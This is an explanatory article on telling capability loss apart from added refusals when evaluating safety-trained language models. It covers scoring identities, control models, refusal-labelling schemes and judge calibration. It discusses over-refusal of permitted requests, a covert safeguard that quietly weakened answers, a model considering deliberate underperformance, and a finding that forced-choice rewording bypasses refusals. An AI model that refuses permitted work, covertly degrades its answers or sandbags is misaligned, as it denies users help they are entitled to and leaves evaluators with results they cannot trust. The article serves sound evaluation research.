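# Separating capability loss from added refusals when measuring the cost of safety training

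## Why a lower score after safety training is ambiguous

When a model's test scores fall after safety training, the model may have become worse at the subject. It may also be declining questions that it could still answer, and it may be right to decline some of them. The way testers count refusals can change a score substantially. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic's language model Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% on a test of graduate-level science questions when a second model answered the questions it refused, and 55.56% when the testers counted those refusals as failures.

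### Safety training, filters and scores

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing, then train it further to shape how it responds to people. Safety training is the part of this further training meant to make the model decline harmful requests and behave safely. Much of it follows a recipe that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Contractors wrote examples of good responses, which the model learned to imitate. They then ranked several of the model's outputs from best to worst, and the team trained a second model to predict those rankings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model towards outputs that the second model rated highly. InstructGPT's training aimed mostly at following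 instructions, but the same procedure can teach refusals if the examples and rankings favour them.

All of these steps change the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A safeguard filter is a separate classifier that checks requests and blocks or reroutes the ones it flags, without changing the weights. Fable 5's refusals on the science test came from a filter like this, in which Anthropic's classifiers screened each prompt before it reached the model. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, with guardrails added. The gap between Fable 5's two scores is therefore not evidence that training damaged the model. A drop after safety training is harder to interpret, because the training could have changed both what the model can do and what it refuses to do.

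A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Software gives the model each question, extracts the final answer from the response (often by matching a text pattern) and compares it with the answer key. Accuracy is the fraction of questions answered correctly. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual scoring rule, which gives one point for a correct answer and none for a blank or an "I don't know". Under that rule, a refusal scores the same as a wrong answer.

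### What can lower the score

An abstention is any response that withholds an answer, whatever the reason. *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (2024) uses the word similarly broadly, for withholding an answer that would be incorrect, unknown or unsafe. A refusal is an abstention that occurs because the model treats the request as forbidden by a content rule. Several of the causes below are abstentions, and a table of scores does not distinguish between them.

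**Capability loss** is a drop in how well the model does when it tries to answer, measured on the same questions before and after safety training. Suppose a chemistry test asks for the oxidation state of manganese in potassium permanganate. The model correctly answers +7 before the training but incorrectly answers +4 afterwards.

**Over-refusal** is a refusal of a request that the stated policy permits. For example, a safety-trained model asked what gas forms when bleach and ammonia mix might reply that it cannot help with dangerous chemicals, even though a household-safety leaflet would answer the question. Researchers have built benchmarks from such questions, which *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes as harmless in context but superficially risky in their wording. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) suggests a cause. It tracked how likely a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B,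 was to refuse three prompts during safety fine-tuning: a toxic one, one that only seemed toxic, and a normal one. Early in training, the model already tended to refuse even the normal prompt, although its general capability held up. The paper's explanation is that training the model to refuse one toxic prompt also makes it more likely to refuse any prompt it processes in a similar way. The result shows that refusals can spread without any loss of ability, though three prompts are too few to show how common this is.

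A **warranted refusal** also loses the point, but the model has done what its safety training was for. For example, it might decline a biology benchmark question about which mutation would help a particular virus spread between people. Whether a refusal is warranted depends on the policy in force, so it cannot be judged from its wording alone. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, wanted their assistant to politely refuse to aid in a dangerous act, but also noted that judgements of harm vary with people, culture and context.

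**Uncertainty abstention** means that a model withholds an answer because it does not know or is unsure. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. "I don't know" would have been a better response and would have earned the same zero. Abstaining lowers the score when guesses sometimes succeed. On 100 four-option questions about which a model knows nothing, it would earn about 25 points by guessing and none by admitting ignorance. Training can make a model more likely to abstain. When Ouyang and colleagues told their models to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, InstructGPT tended to be truthful and uninformative, while GPT-3 was worse at withholding answers.

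**Artefacts** are faults in the test or its grading. For example, when asked to pick the planet closest to the Sun from options A to D, the trained model writes a friendly paragraph about Mercury but never gives the letter, so the software finds no answer to mark. On a long mathematics problem, the model may reach the output limit before it writes the final line. Such effects can be larger than the effect being studied. On Lambada, a test in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, Askell and colleagues found that formatting changed the scores far more than their alignment method did.

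Artefacts can also distort safety scores. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models on tasks with single-letter or yes-or-no answers. Some of the models then lost the ability to respond coherently and gave one-character replies to questions about harmful acts. An automatic judge labelled many of these replies unsafe, counting incoherence as a loss of safety.

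### Accuracy as a product

Evaluators can start by separating how often a model answers from how often its answers are right. Suppose a benchmark has N questions, the model answers A of them and C of those answers are correct. Coverage is A/N, the share of questions that the model answers itself. Conditional accuracy is C/A, the share of answered questions that it answers correctly. Multiplying them cancels A:

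accuracy = C/N = (A/N) × (C/A) = coverage × conditional accuracy

If withheld answers earn nothing, the score of any model that answers at least one question is the share of questions it answers multiplied by its conditional accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the questions it answers. Suppose a model answered everything and scored 80% before safety training, and now scores 60%. If it still answers everything, its conditional accuracy has fallen to 60%. But if it now answers only 75% of the questions, its conditional accuracy is still 80%, because 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60.

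Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) observed something close to this second pattern in *The Alignment Veto*, which compared language models' answers to survey questions with those of people in the Middle East and North Africa. Across three successive stages of post-training, OLMo-32B refused 9.3%, 18.6% and then 35.7% of the prompts on sensitive topics such as gender equality and religious tolerance. The answers it did give scored 0.599, 0.670 and 0.667, where 1 is a perfect match with the survey average. So refusals nearly quadrupled, while the score for the remaining answers ended higher than it started.

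The identity alone does not establish the cause. Coverage falls when a model refuses a request, whether or not it should, and when it abstains because it is uncertain. It also falls as an artefact of grading if the grader records an unreadable response as blank.

Conditional accuracy can also mislead, because the model may be answering a different set of questions than before. Imagine 100 questions, half of them on biology. The earlier model answers all of them and gets 45 of the biology questions and 35 of the others right, an accuracy of 80%. After safety training, it refuses all the biology questions and answers the rest exactly as before. Its conditional accuracy falls to 35 out of 50, or 70%, although none of its answers got worse. If it had refused the other half instead, its conditional accuracy would have risen to 90%. OLMo-32B's steady scores could mislead in the same way, because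 it answered fewer questions at each stage and those may have been the easier ones.

A separate safety benchmark will not resolve this ambiguity. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) notes that a model that refuses indiscriminately satisfies every safety metric it reports. A higher safety score beside a lower capability score could therefore come from appropriate refusals or from a model that refuses nearly everything. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government bodies for AI measurement, advises evaluators to measure the components of a skill separately, or at least to keep them from confounding the intended measurement. Willingness to answer is such a component whenever a test touches on restricted subjects.

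### The "alignment tax"

Researchers often use the term *alignment tax* for the performance a model loses when it is made safer. Wiktionary traces the term to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2021, Askell and colleagues tested for this loss by giving models coding problems with and without a long prompt made of fourteen sample conversations with a polite and helpful assistant. Small models did worse with the prompt, while the two largest did better. They cautioned that stronger interventions might still reduce performance.

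Ouyang and colleagues then reported that, after training, InstructGPT scored below GPT-3 on tests of reading comprehension, commonsense completion and translation from French. Comparing the scores directly was a reasonable way to measure the loss, because a model has little reason to refuse a question about a newspaper passage. The method became standard. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) compares a tuned model with its starting point on question answering, reading and translation, and Huang and colleagues' *Safety Tax* (2025) compares reasoning models before and after safety training.

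In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who co-led the InstructGPT team, wrote that if an unaligned model has performance Z on some capability and the aligned model performs worse, there is a performance tax on that capability. Leike preferred to express the tax as the extra computing power the aligned model needs at the time of use to get back to Z. If it always has to produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. This conversion works when a model has become less reliable, but not when it firmly refuses, because a second attempt will not change the refusal. Leike recognised that refusing legitimate uses might be a further performance tax that the usual comparisons left out.

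Some later papers report refusals separately. *QA-LIGN* (2025), a paper on a safety-training method, defines the alignment tax as a drop in the model's original capabilities and measures false refusals on separate sets of harmless prompts. This is an improvement, but a refusal rate on one set of prompts doesn't show how many questions the model declined on another. Terms also vary between papers. Zahraei and colleagues use "safety tax" for a difference in refusal rates, with no accuracy score involved. The instruction-tuned models they tested refused 23.9% of sensitive questions and 12.4% of benign ones, a tax of 11.5 points.

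In March 2026 Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, objected that the concept "has no mathematical definition" and that researchers simply subtract one benchmark score from another. Young's proposal is geometric. A model's internal state at a given layer is a list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space of many dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to a direction v in that space and that each capability corresponds to a direction too, namely the one in which a measure of that capability rises fastest. The capability directions together span a subspace C. The tax rate is the squared length of the part of v that lies inside C:

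τ = ‖P_C v‖²

Here P_C is the projection onto C, and v has length 1, so τ lies between 0 and 1. At τ = 0 a developer can move the model towards safety without affecting any measured capability, while at τ = 1 every such move changes at least one. If training can shift the internal state by at most B, the largest safety gain that leaves the measured capabilities unchanged is B√(1 − τ). For example, with a single capability at an angle of 60 degrees to safety, τ is 0.25 and that gain is about 87% of B.

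The definition is precise, but it assumes that safety and capability behave like straight directions. Squaring also discards the sign, so τ can be high even when safety and capability rise together. An evaluator must also choose a measure of capability to apply the definition. If that measure marks refused questions as wrong, a change in willingness alone will register as a change in capability, and τ won't separate capability loss from added refusals.

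### What a developer does with the diagnosis

If the model has lost ability, the remedy is to retrain it differently. Ouyang and colleagues mixed updates on pretraining text into InstructGPT's reinforcement learning. This reduced the regressions on every test and raised the commonsense score above GPT-3's, though InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on reading comprehension and translation. Increasing the penalty for drifting from the starting model worked less well and never fully restored the reading scores.

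Fixing over-refusal means moving the refusal boundary. If the refusals come from the trained model, the developer could add harmless look-alike questions, with proper answers, to the training data. If they come from a safeguard filter, the developer can retune the classifier without changing the model. Zahraei and colleagues found that refused answers and wrong answers respond to different fixes. Models often refused 11 of their 29 sensitive questions but matched the surveys well when they did answer. Asking how an average person from the country would respond got models to answer some of these questions. On another nine questions, models answered readily but diverged from the surveys. Rewording could not help with those because the models were not refusing, and the researchers expect that only new training data would.

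When the refusals are warranted, the developer accepts the lower score as a consequence of the policy. A lower score may also be acceptable when the model abstains because it is uncertain, and Kalai and colleagues would rather change how benchmarks are scored than have models keep guessing. If the drop is an artefact of the test, the developer should fix the test and rerun it before changing the model.

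A developer who mistakes capability loss for over-refusal will loosen the refusal boundary, which lets through more harmful answers and restores none of the lost ability. A developer who makes the opposite mistake will waste a training run teaching the model material it already knows. Leike thought that a performance tax of 10% might be prohibitive in a competitive market, so overestimating the tax by counting warranted refusals as lost ability could give a company an unjustified reason to cut back its safety training.

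## Setting up the comparison and labelling each response

### Choosing the models to compare

The cleanest way to measure the effect of safety training is to test the same model just before and just after it. Developers usually have both versions because they save copies of a model's weights, known as checkpoints, during training. Outsiders often have to compare two released models, which may also differ in size, pretraining data and much else.

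Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, made both kinds of comparison at OpenAI. They tested safe completion, which rewards a model for giving as much help as the policy allows, against older training that taught models either to comply or to refuse. Their controlled pair shared an architecture, pretraining data and the rest of the post-training, and differed only in the style of safety training. The other pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, were released models that differed in many ways. On prompts with malicious intent, GPT-5 Thinking gave safe responses 10 percentage points more often than o3, but the two controlled models were about equally safe. The team suggested that safe completion suits stronger models especially well. That may be right, but comparing the released models can't establish it, because GPT-5 Thinking might have been safer than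 o3 for other reasons.

If the suspected cause is a safeguard filter, the right comparison is between the same weights with and without the filter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 confirms that the two models have the same weights. When testers run both under the same conditions, any difference in score beyond chance comes from the safeguards.

Some developers also keep a "helpful-only" version of a model, which has not been trained to be harmless. Anthropic used an early helpful-only version of Mythos 5 for some of its tests on biological weapons. Anthropic expected this version's relevant capabilities to be broadly similar to the final model's but did not compare the two directly. A helpful-only version is less suitable for the comparison than the checkpoint just before safety training, because it may come from a different point in training.

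### Adding a control

Training a model on almost any new material can weaken skills that the material doesn't exercise, so a drop after safety training might be ordinary forgetting. To check, the evaluator needs to train a third model as a control, starting from the earlier checkpoint and using the same settings and amount of training, but on harmless data such as cookery questions.

Suppose the earlier checkpoint scores 80%, the control 78% and the safety-trained model 71%. Harmless training lowered the control's score by two points, so only seven of the nine points the safety-trained model lost are attributable to the safety data. Those seven could still come from refusals, lost ability or both.

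Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, used controls to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model behave badly on unrelated prompts. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same prompts, using the same settings and random seed but good responses instead of bad ones. The controls showed almost no misalignment, so the bad behaviour must have come from the bad responses rather than from the prompts or fine-tuning itself.

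The team measured ability separately, using tests of science knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following. They flagged any model that lost more than five points on average while becoming more misaligned. Ministral-3-14B, which became the most misaligned of the eight, lost 6.67 points, so some of its apparent misalignment may be lost ability.

An evaluator of safety training can't copy this design exactly, because much safety data pairs a harmful request with a refusal, and swapping the refusal for a helpful answer would train the control to assist with harm. A practical control instead pairs harmless requests with helpful answers, matched to the safety data in number, length and format. Matching the subject also helps. If much of the safety data is about chemistry, harmless chemistry questions make a fairer control than requests for poems. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only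 once on each dataset, so their error margins don't include chance differences between training runs. Evaluators with the resources should repeat both the safety training and the control training with several random seeds.

### Conditions to fix and record

Test conditions can change a score as much as training does. The evaluator should keep the following the same for every model in the comparison, and publish them with the results:

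- The full prompt, including any hidden instructions, worked examples and required answer format.
- The limit on output length, and the reasoning effort if the model has such a setting. Anthropic attributed a change in one model's score on OSWorld, a test of computer use, partly to raising the limit from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens (pieces of text) per turn.
- The sampling settings and the number of attempts. Models choose their words partly at random, so one may answer a question on Monday and refuse it on Tuesday. Anthropic's standard set-up averages five attempts.
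- The agent software, or harness, which passes tasks to the model and runs its commands. Anthropic changed harness for Terminal-Bench, a coding test, because at one effort setting the old one had 2.7 times as many timeouts.
- The date and the exact model version, since a provider can change what a model refuses after releasing it.
- The fallback setting, which determines what happens when a filter stops a request. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request to Fable 5 went automatically to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In its main programming interface, the default was to block the request.

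When the bioinformatics company LatchBio ran Anthropic's Fable 5.1 through its biology benchmarks, the refusal rate depended heavily on the harness. On SpatialBench-Verified, the model refused 49.3% of the time under a harness called Pi and 16.8% under Anthropic's own Claude Code. An evaluator who changed harnesses between two runs could have mistaken that 32.5-point gap for an effect of training. A fixed correction could not remove the harness effect, because its direction varied by model. Pi produced more refusals than Claude Code on every benchmark LatchBio tried with Fable 5.1, but with Opus 5, another Anthropic model, Claude Code produced more on all the benchmarks outside biosecurity.

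The evaluator also has to read the whole record of a task, because models often refuse partway through, and someone who read only the opening lines would label many of these runs as attempts. On biosecurity tasks most refusals came almost instantly, which suggested to LatchBio that a classifier had blocked the request itself. On the other benchmarks most came after the model had begun its analysis. In the median case it had written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands, and 40% of these mid-task refusals involved opening a particular kind of data file. Long tasks give a filter more chances to fire, and Fable 5.1 refused every one of LatchBio's longest tasks.

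On another benchmark, TxBench-PP, Fable 5.1 answered only 7 of 100 tasks. LatchBio concluded that it could hardly make a quantitative comparison with Opus 5's ability, because Fable 5.1 gave so few answers and the two models attempted problems of different difficulty. Even if all seven answers were right, a 95% confidence interval for the accuracy would run from about 59% to 100%. That calculation also treats the seven as a random sample, but the refusals depended on subject matter. Fable 5.1 never refused tasks about model organisms such as zebrafish and mice, and almost always refused tasks about pathogens.

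### Option probabilities and generated text

Some multiple-choice software scores a model without generating a reply. It compares the probabilities that the model assigns to each option as the next piece of text and records the most probable option as the answer, so it cannot register a refusal. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of starting its reply with an apology, a 6% chance of starting with B, and a 4% chance of starting with one of the other three letters. The software compares only the letters and records B. Coverage is therefore always 100%, and a lower score has to come from a change in how the model ranks the options.

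If the model writes its reply and the software grades the text, refusals are visible, but they score zero unless someone labels them. The evaluator needs generated text from both models, because scoring the model before safety training by probabilities and the model after it by text would make every refusal look like capability loss. Option probabilities are also worth saving where available, since they give a clue to what the model would have answered if it had not refused.

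Multiple-choice questions may draw fewer refusals than open ones, even when the model writes its own reply. Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite work in which rewriting harmful requests as forced choices systematically bypassed refusals. A refusal rate measured in one format therefore may not apply to another.

### A labelling scheme

Eight labels cover the responses that matter for this comparison. The evaluator works down the table and stops at the first label that fits.

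| Label | When to use it | Did the tested model answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Filter block | A filter stopped the request and no model answered | No |
| Fallback answer | A second model answered instead | No |
| Unusable output | The text is incoherent, irrelevant, cut off or impossible to grade | No |
| Correct | The model gave a final answer that matches the key | Yes |
| Wrong | The model gave a final answer that does not match the key | Yes |
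| Partial answer | The model addressed the question but left out what the key asks for | No |
| Refusal | The model declined because it took a content rule to forbid answering | No |
| Uncertainty abstention | The model declined because it did not know or was unsure | No |

If the question is which gas forms when bleach and ammonia mix, "Chloramine, so open a window" is correct, because adding a warning doesn't make the answer wrong. "Some cleaning products give off toxic fumes together, so store them apart" is a partial answer. "I can't help with dangerous chemicals" is a refusal, and "I'm not sure which gas it is" is an uncertainty abstention.

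Fallback answers need to be graded separately and credited to the second model. On Terminal-Bench, Anthropic reported 84.3% for Fable 5, but in 20.9% of attempts a safeguard stopped the model and Opus 4.8 finished the task. The score therefore reflects the product a customer would use, and only partly Fable 5 itself.

The evaluator should record why each unusable response is unusable. If the model answered in an unexpected format, the evaluator can fix the grading and relabel the response as correct or wrong. If the response is incoherent, and the model answered coherently before safety training, the model may have lost ability. Leaving incoherent responses out of conditional accuracy would hide that loss, so the evaluator should also calculate it with them counted as wrong.

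Partial answers have become more important as developers have moved away from flat refusals. In the safe-completion training that Yuan and colleagues describe, each response gets a safety score and a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, which are multiplied to give the reward. A full answer that breaks the policy therefore gets no reward, however useful it is, while a response that withholds the dangerous details but offers other useful help can get a high one. When the team asked GPT-5 for the current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, it withheld the numbers, named the relevant safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers. A benchmark that scored responses on whether they gave the current would have to count the question as unanswered, even though the reply included several helpful paragraphs.

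Their grading scale for helpfulness has four levels: no value, safety information only, partial help and full help. It helps identify partial answers, but its lowest level includes both flat refusals and irrelevant replies, which an evaluator looking for capability loss has to keep apart. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) separates them by sorting responses into complete refusals, partial refusals, non-refusals and failures (irrelevant or nonsensical replies). However, it counts "I don't know" as a complete refusal, so it doesn't distinguish a lack of knowledge from caution.

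von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, proposed the distinction that this merger loses. They divided refusals into those where the model should not do as asked, for example because of privacy, the law or hazardous information, and those where it cannot, for example because it lacks a skill or the necessary facts. On a test of knowledge, "should not" corresponds to a refusal and most of "cannot" to an uncertainty abstention. The wording of a reply is a poor guide to which applies. "Sorry, I can't help with that" is one of the team's examples of a "should not" refusal.

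The two groups contain sixteen finer categories, and a response can belong to several. For example, if a user requests a graphic image from a model that only writes text, the model both cannot and should not produce it. When four people independently categorised 501 refusals, all four chose the same category in only 27% of cases, and the best language model matched the majority's choice about 52% of the time. The team had deliberately picked unusual refusals, so ordinary ones should be easier to categorise. They also found that models often decline in one short sentence without giving a reason, and more careful labelling cannot supply the missing reason.

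Two groups are enough to compare the model before and after safety training, and sorting into two should produce less disagreement than sorting into sixteen. When the reason for not answering remains unclear, the evaluator can record that and report the refusal rate with and without those cases. Coverage stays the same either way, because the model gave no answer in those cases, whatever the reason.

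### Finding refusals automatically

A large evaluation produces too many responses for people to read, so software has to do most of the labelling. The cheapest method, string matching, searches for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". It can both count answers as refusals and miss real refusals. *sudoLLM* (2025) gives the example of a reply to a medical question in which the model said it was sorry to hear about the user's discomfort and then gave advice. A search for "sorry" would count that reply as a refusal. Missed refusals can be the bigger problem. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared automatic labels with human ones on 200 responses from 32 models. A list of 31 phrases was right about 93% of the responses it flagged as refusals, but it missed 41 of the 94 refusals in the sample, mostly because the models had declined in indirect language.

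Language models acting as judges did better on the same responses. OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed with the human labels 94% of the time and a small judge trained to detect refusals did so 90% of the time, compared with 77.5% for the phrase list. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found a narrower gap on responses to XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming wording, with 96.3% agreement for a judge called WildGuard and 90.0% for string matching. Its human annotators agreed with one another on 89.7% to 95.3% of responses, so there was little room for a judge to do better.

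*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) defends string matching for XSTest on the grounds that it is easy to reproduce and that earlier researchers had checked it against human labels. But its figures show a problem with using string matching to compare models before and after training. String matching found more refusals than the judge Llama Guard 3 on models with further training, but fewer on the base model, which had only been pretrained (0.4% against 3.2%). The paper attributes this to base models not reliably using the standard refusal phrases. A detector with the same error rates on both models would understate the change in refusals but get its direction right. If the error rates differ, as they may when safety training teaches the model stock phrases, the detector can report a rise in refusals where there was none.

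Judges also make mistakes that favour one conclusion. Zahraei and colleagues detected refusals to their survey questions with a phrase search followed by a small language model. Three people checked 500 of the responses that this judge had labelled as refusals and found that 27.2% contained a real answer. The team then built a screen for such errors, checked it against the human labels, and applied it to all 218,901 refusal labels, flagging 36.5% as probably wrong. Their main finding, that models refused sensitive questions more often than benign ones, still held after relabelling, but coverage calculated from the original labels would have been much too low.

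Using two judges from different model families reduces the risk that both share a bias, such as the same sense of what is safe. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* chose its two judges this way for that reason. It used models as judges because fixed rules could not handle soft refusals and partial help. On borderline responses, its judges agreed much more often about whether a response was safe than about which of three finer categories it belonged to. Domingues and colleagues also used two judges, and allowed for uncertainty in each one's judgment. Each judge could give a score or a refusal marker, and the team read the probabilities it assigned to both. If the marker was more probable than all the scores together, they recorded a refusal. If the marker and the scores together had a probability below 25%, they set the response aside. Such responses are good candidates for human review.

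Providers sometimes supply the label themselves. When a filter blocks a request to Fable 5 through Anthropic's main programming interface, the reply includes a reason with a standard category. If the developer has turned on automatic fallback, the reply also records the fallback. The evaluator should save these codes and use them first, because they identify filter blocks and fallback answers directly. They don't cover refusals that the model writes itself, which still need a judge. They also don't show whether a block was warranted, because they record only what the classifier detected.

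### Correcting the judge with a hand-labelled sample

A modest amount of human labelling can correct the coverage figure. For example, suppose a model answered all 500 questions on a test before safety training and got 400 right, or 80%. After training, the answer-matching software finds 302 correct answers, so accuracy has fallen to 60.4%. A separate judge sorts the new responses into 350 that answer the question and 150 that withhold an answer. Coverage seems to be 350/500, or 70%, and conditional accuracy 302/350, or 86%. Safety training seems to have made the model refuse a lot and also improved its answers.

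The evaluator now picks responses at random from both piles and reads them. Of 50 that the judge labelled as withheld, 14 contain an answer, which is 28%. Of 100 that it labelled as answered, 4 withhold one, which is 4%. Applying those rates to the full piles gives the corrected number of answers:

150 × 0.28 + 350 × 0.96 = 42 + 336 = 378

Coverage is therefore about 75.6%, and conditional accuracy is 302/378, or about 80%. This is close to the accuracy before, so the apparent improvement has gone. In general, if the judge labels W responses as withheld and A as answered, and the hand-labelled samples give error rates of w and a in those groups, the estimated number of answers is Ww + A(1 − a).

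The samples are small, so the corrected coverage has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points. Reading more of the withheld responses would narrow that margin fastest, because the judge makes most of its mistakes there.

People need to check samples of both the responses the judge labelled as refusals and those it labelled as answers. Zahraei and colleagues had people read 500 responses, all of which the judge had labelled as refusals, so their check could find answers mislabelled as refusals but not refusals mislabelled as answers. The earlier model needs its own sample, because the judge's error rates may differ between the two models. The people labelling should not know which model produced each response.

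### Judges and incoherent output

A judge is least reliable when the response makes no sense. Vishnubhotla and colleagues documented this in June 2026 by fine-tuning four small models on five harmless datasets and then asking them 1,840 unsafe questions. After one model, Qwen-3-4B, was trained on a set of multiple-choice science questions called ARC, its accuracy on ARC rose from 78% to 87%, while the share of its safety responses that Llama Guard 3 labelled harmful rose from 27% to 49%. The second increase doesn't establish that the model became more dangerous, because Llama Guard 3 may have mislabelled responses that made no sense.

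But checkpoints like this one gave the one-character replies described earlier, and Llama Guard labelled many of them unsafe, even though a reply of just "B" doesn't help anyone commit a crime. The researchers think Llama Guard's training data probably contained nothing like these replies.

They recommend always measuring perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model. They measured it with GPT-2, an old model, and found that the share of Qwen-3-4B's responses that Llama Guard classified as harmful rose with their perplexity. Perplexity can't replace reading the responses, though, because a single letter is a good reply to a multiple-choice question but a useless one to a request for advice. So the labelling scheme checks whether a response is usable before checking whether the model refused.

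Good scores on a capability test don't guarantee coherent replies elsewhere. In experiments by Domingues and colleagues, Qwen3-8B's average score on the three capability tests rose by one point after fine-tuning, while its share of coherent responses fell by 26.5 points on average.

The choice of judge can also reverse a conclusion when the text is readable. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on general instructions for five rounds. Between the first round and the last, the model's responses became less harmful according to one judge, but it complied with more of the unsafe requests according to another. Both can be true, because a model can respond to an unsafe request with harmless general information, so a harmfulness score can't be used as a substitute for a refusal rate.

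### Answers weakened without notice

All of these labels assume that a model or filter leaves some sign when it holds something back. That assumption briefly failed in June 2026 for Claude Fable 5, one of the leading models. According to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), the system card published at launch disclosed that the model would give deliberately weaker help with requests about developing frontier AI models. It would still respond, but the limits would be "not visible to the user". Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

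AI researchers objected strongly, and Anthropic apologised and reversed the policy within two days. According to a statement reproduced in Willison (2026), flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason. The statement also says Anthropic first hid the limits because people can probe a visible safeguard to find its edges, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It adds that a hidden safeguard can be narrower and interrupt fewer legitimate users.

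A hidden limit is the worst case for an evaluator. The model gives a worse answer than it could have, and the correct label is "wrong". Coverage stays the same and conditional accuracy falls, as they would after real capability loss. The limit affected only a small share of traffic, but it could have affected almost every request in a benchmark about building training systems for large models.

The best check is to run the same weights without the safeguards. Evaluators who can't do that can compare the restricted subject with a neighbouring one of similar difficulty. If the model got worse at designing AI training systems but not at other large-scale software engineering, a hidden limit is one possible explanation, although training can also damage one subject more than another. Evaluators can also ask the provider whether any hidden limits applied on the test dates. Fable 5's behaviour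 on these requests changed within days of its launch while its name stayed the same, so results without dates would be hard to interpret.

A model may also hold back without any instruction from a safeguard. Anthropic noticed that its helpful-only version of Mythos 5 sometimes considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of harmful or dual-use biology tasks, but judged that this had not significantly affected its conclusions. Evaluators who can see a model's written reasoning should check it for signs of deliberate underperformance before labelling a wrong answer as lost ability.

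## Splitting the drop between unanswered and wrongly answered questions

Once every response has a label, an evaluator can calculate how much of a lower score comes from questions the model no longer answers and how much from questions it now gets wrong. The quick method uses only the totals from the two runs. Comparing the runs question by question is more reliable, and can lead to the opposite conclusion about whether the model's answers got worse.

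### An example with 1,000 questions

Suppose an evaluator gives a model the same 1,000 questions just before and just after safety training. Before training, the model answers 980 and gets 784 right. After training, it answers 800 and gets 656 right.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 980 | 800 | −180 |
| Correct answers | 784 | 656 | −128 |
| Accuracy | 78.4% | 65.6% | −12.8 points |
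| Coverage | 98% | 80% | −18 points |
| Conditional accuracy | 80% | 82% | +2 points |

The score fell by 12.8 points, yet the answers that the later model gave were right slightly more often.

### Splitting the drop with totals alone

Accuracy is coverage multiplied by conditional accuracy, so any change in accuracy must come from one or both of them. Let coverage go from k₀ to k₁ and conditional accuracy from p₀ to p₁. Then:

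k₁p₁ − k₀p₀ = (k₁ − k₀) × (p₀ + p₁)/2 + (p₁ − p₀) × (k₀ + k₁)/2

The part with k₁ − k₀ is the change in coverage, valued at the average conditional accuracy of the two models. The part with p₁ − p₀ is the change in conditional accuracy, valued at their average coverage. In the example:

(−0.18 × 0.81) + (0.02 × 0.89) = −0.146 + 0.018 = −0.128

So the fall in coverage contributed −14.6 points and the rise in conditional accuracy contributed +1.8.

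Taking averages avoids an arbitrary choice between the two models. Valuing the lost coverage at the earlier model's conditional accuracy of 80% gives −14.4 and +1.6, while valuing it at the later model's 82% gives −14.8 and +2.0. Both pairs add up to −12.8, and neither is more correct. The averaged version lies halfway between them.

An evaluator who stopped here would report that safety training made the model answer less often, and would wrongly conclude that it slightly improved the model's answers.

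### Splitting the drop question by question

With the individual results, the evaluator can sort the questions by which of the two models answered them.

| Who answered | Questions | Correct before | Correct after | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 790 | 664 | 648 | −1.6 points |
| Only the earlier model | 190 | 120 | 0 | −12.0 points |
| Only the later model | 10 | 0 | 8 | +0.8 points |
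| Neither model | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 784 | 656 | −12.8 points |

Both models answered 790 of the same questions, which are the matched questions. The later model got 16 fewer of these right than the earlier model, which lowered its score by 1.6 points. It also withheld answers to 190 questions, 120 of which the earlier model had answered correctly, and this lowered its score by another 12 points. It gained back 0.8 points by answering 10 questions that the earlier model had not and getting 8 of them right.

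Most of the drop still comes from unanswered questions. But the later model did worse on the questions where a direct comparison is possible, whereas the calculation from totals had shown an improvement.

### Why conditional accuracy rose while the answers got worse

The 190 questions that the later model stopped answering were harder than the rest. The earlier model got 120 of them right (63%), compared with 664 of the 790 matched questions (84%). Dropping the harder questions raised the average through a selection effect, as in the earlier biology example.

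The earlier model's conditional accuracy was 80.0% over the 980 questions it answered. If it had skipped the 190 hard questions and answered the other 790 exactly as before, that figure would have been 84.1%, about 4.1 points higher. The later model's extra mistakes on the matched questions lowered it by 2.0 points to 82.0%, and the ten newly answered questions barely changed it. The published figures would show only the net rise from 80% to 82%.

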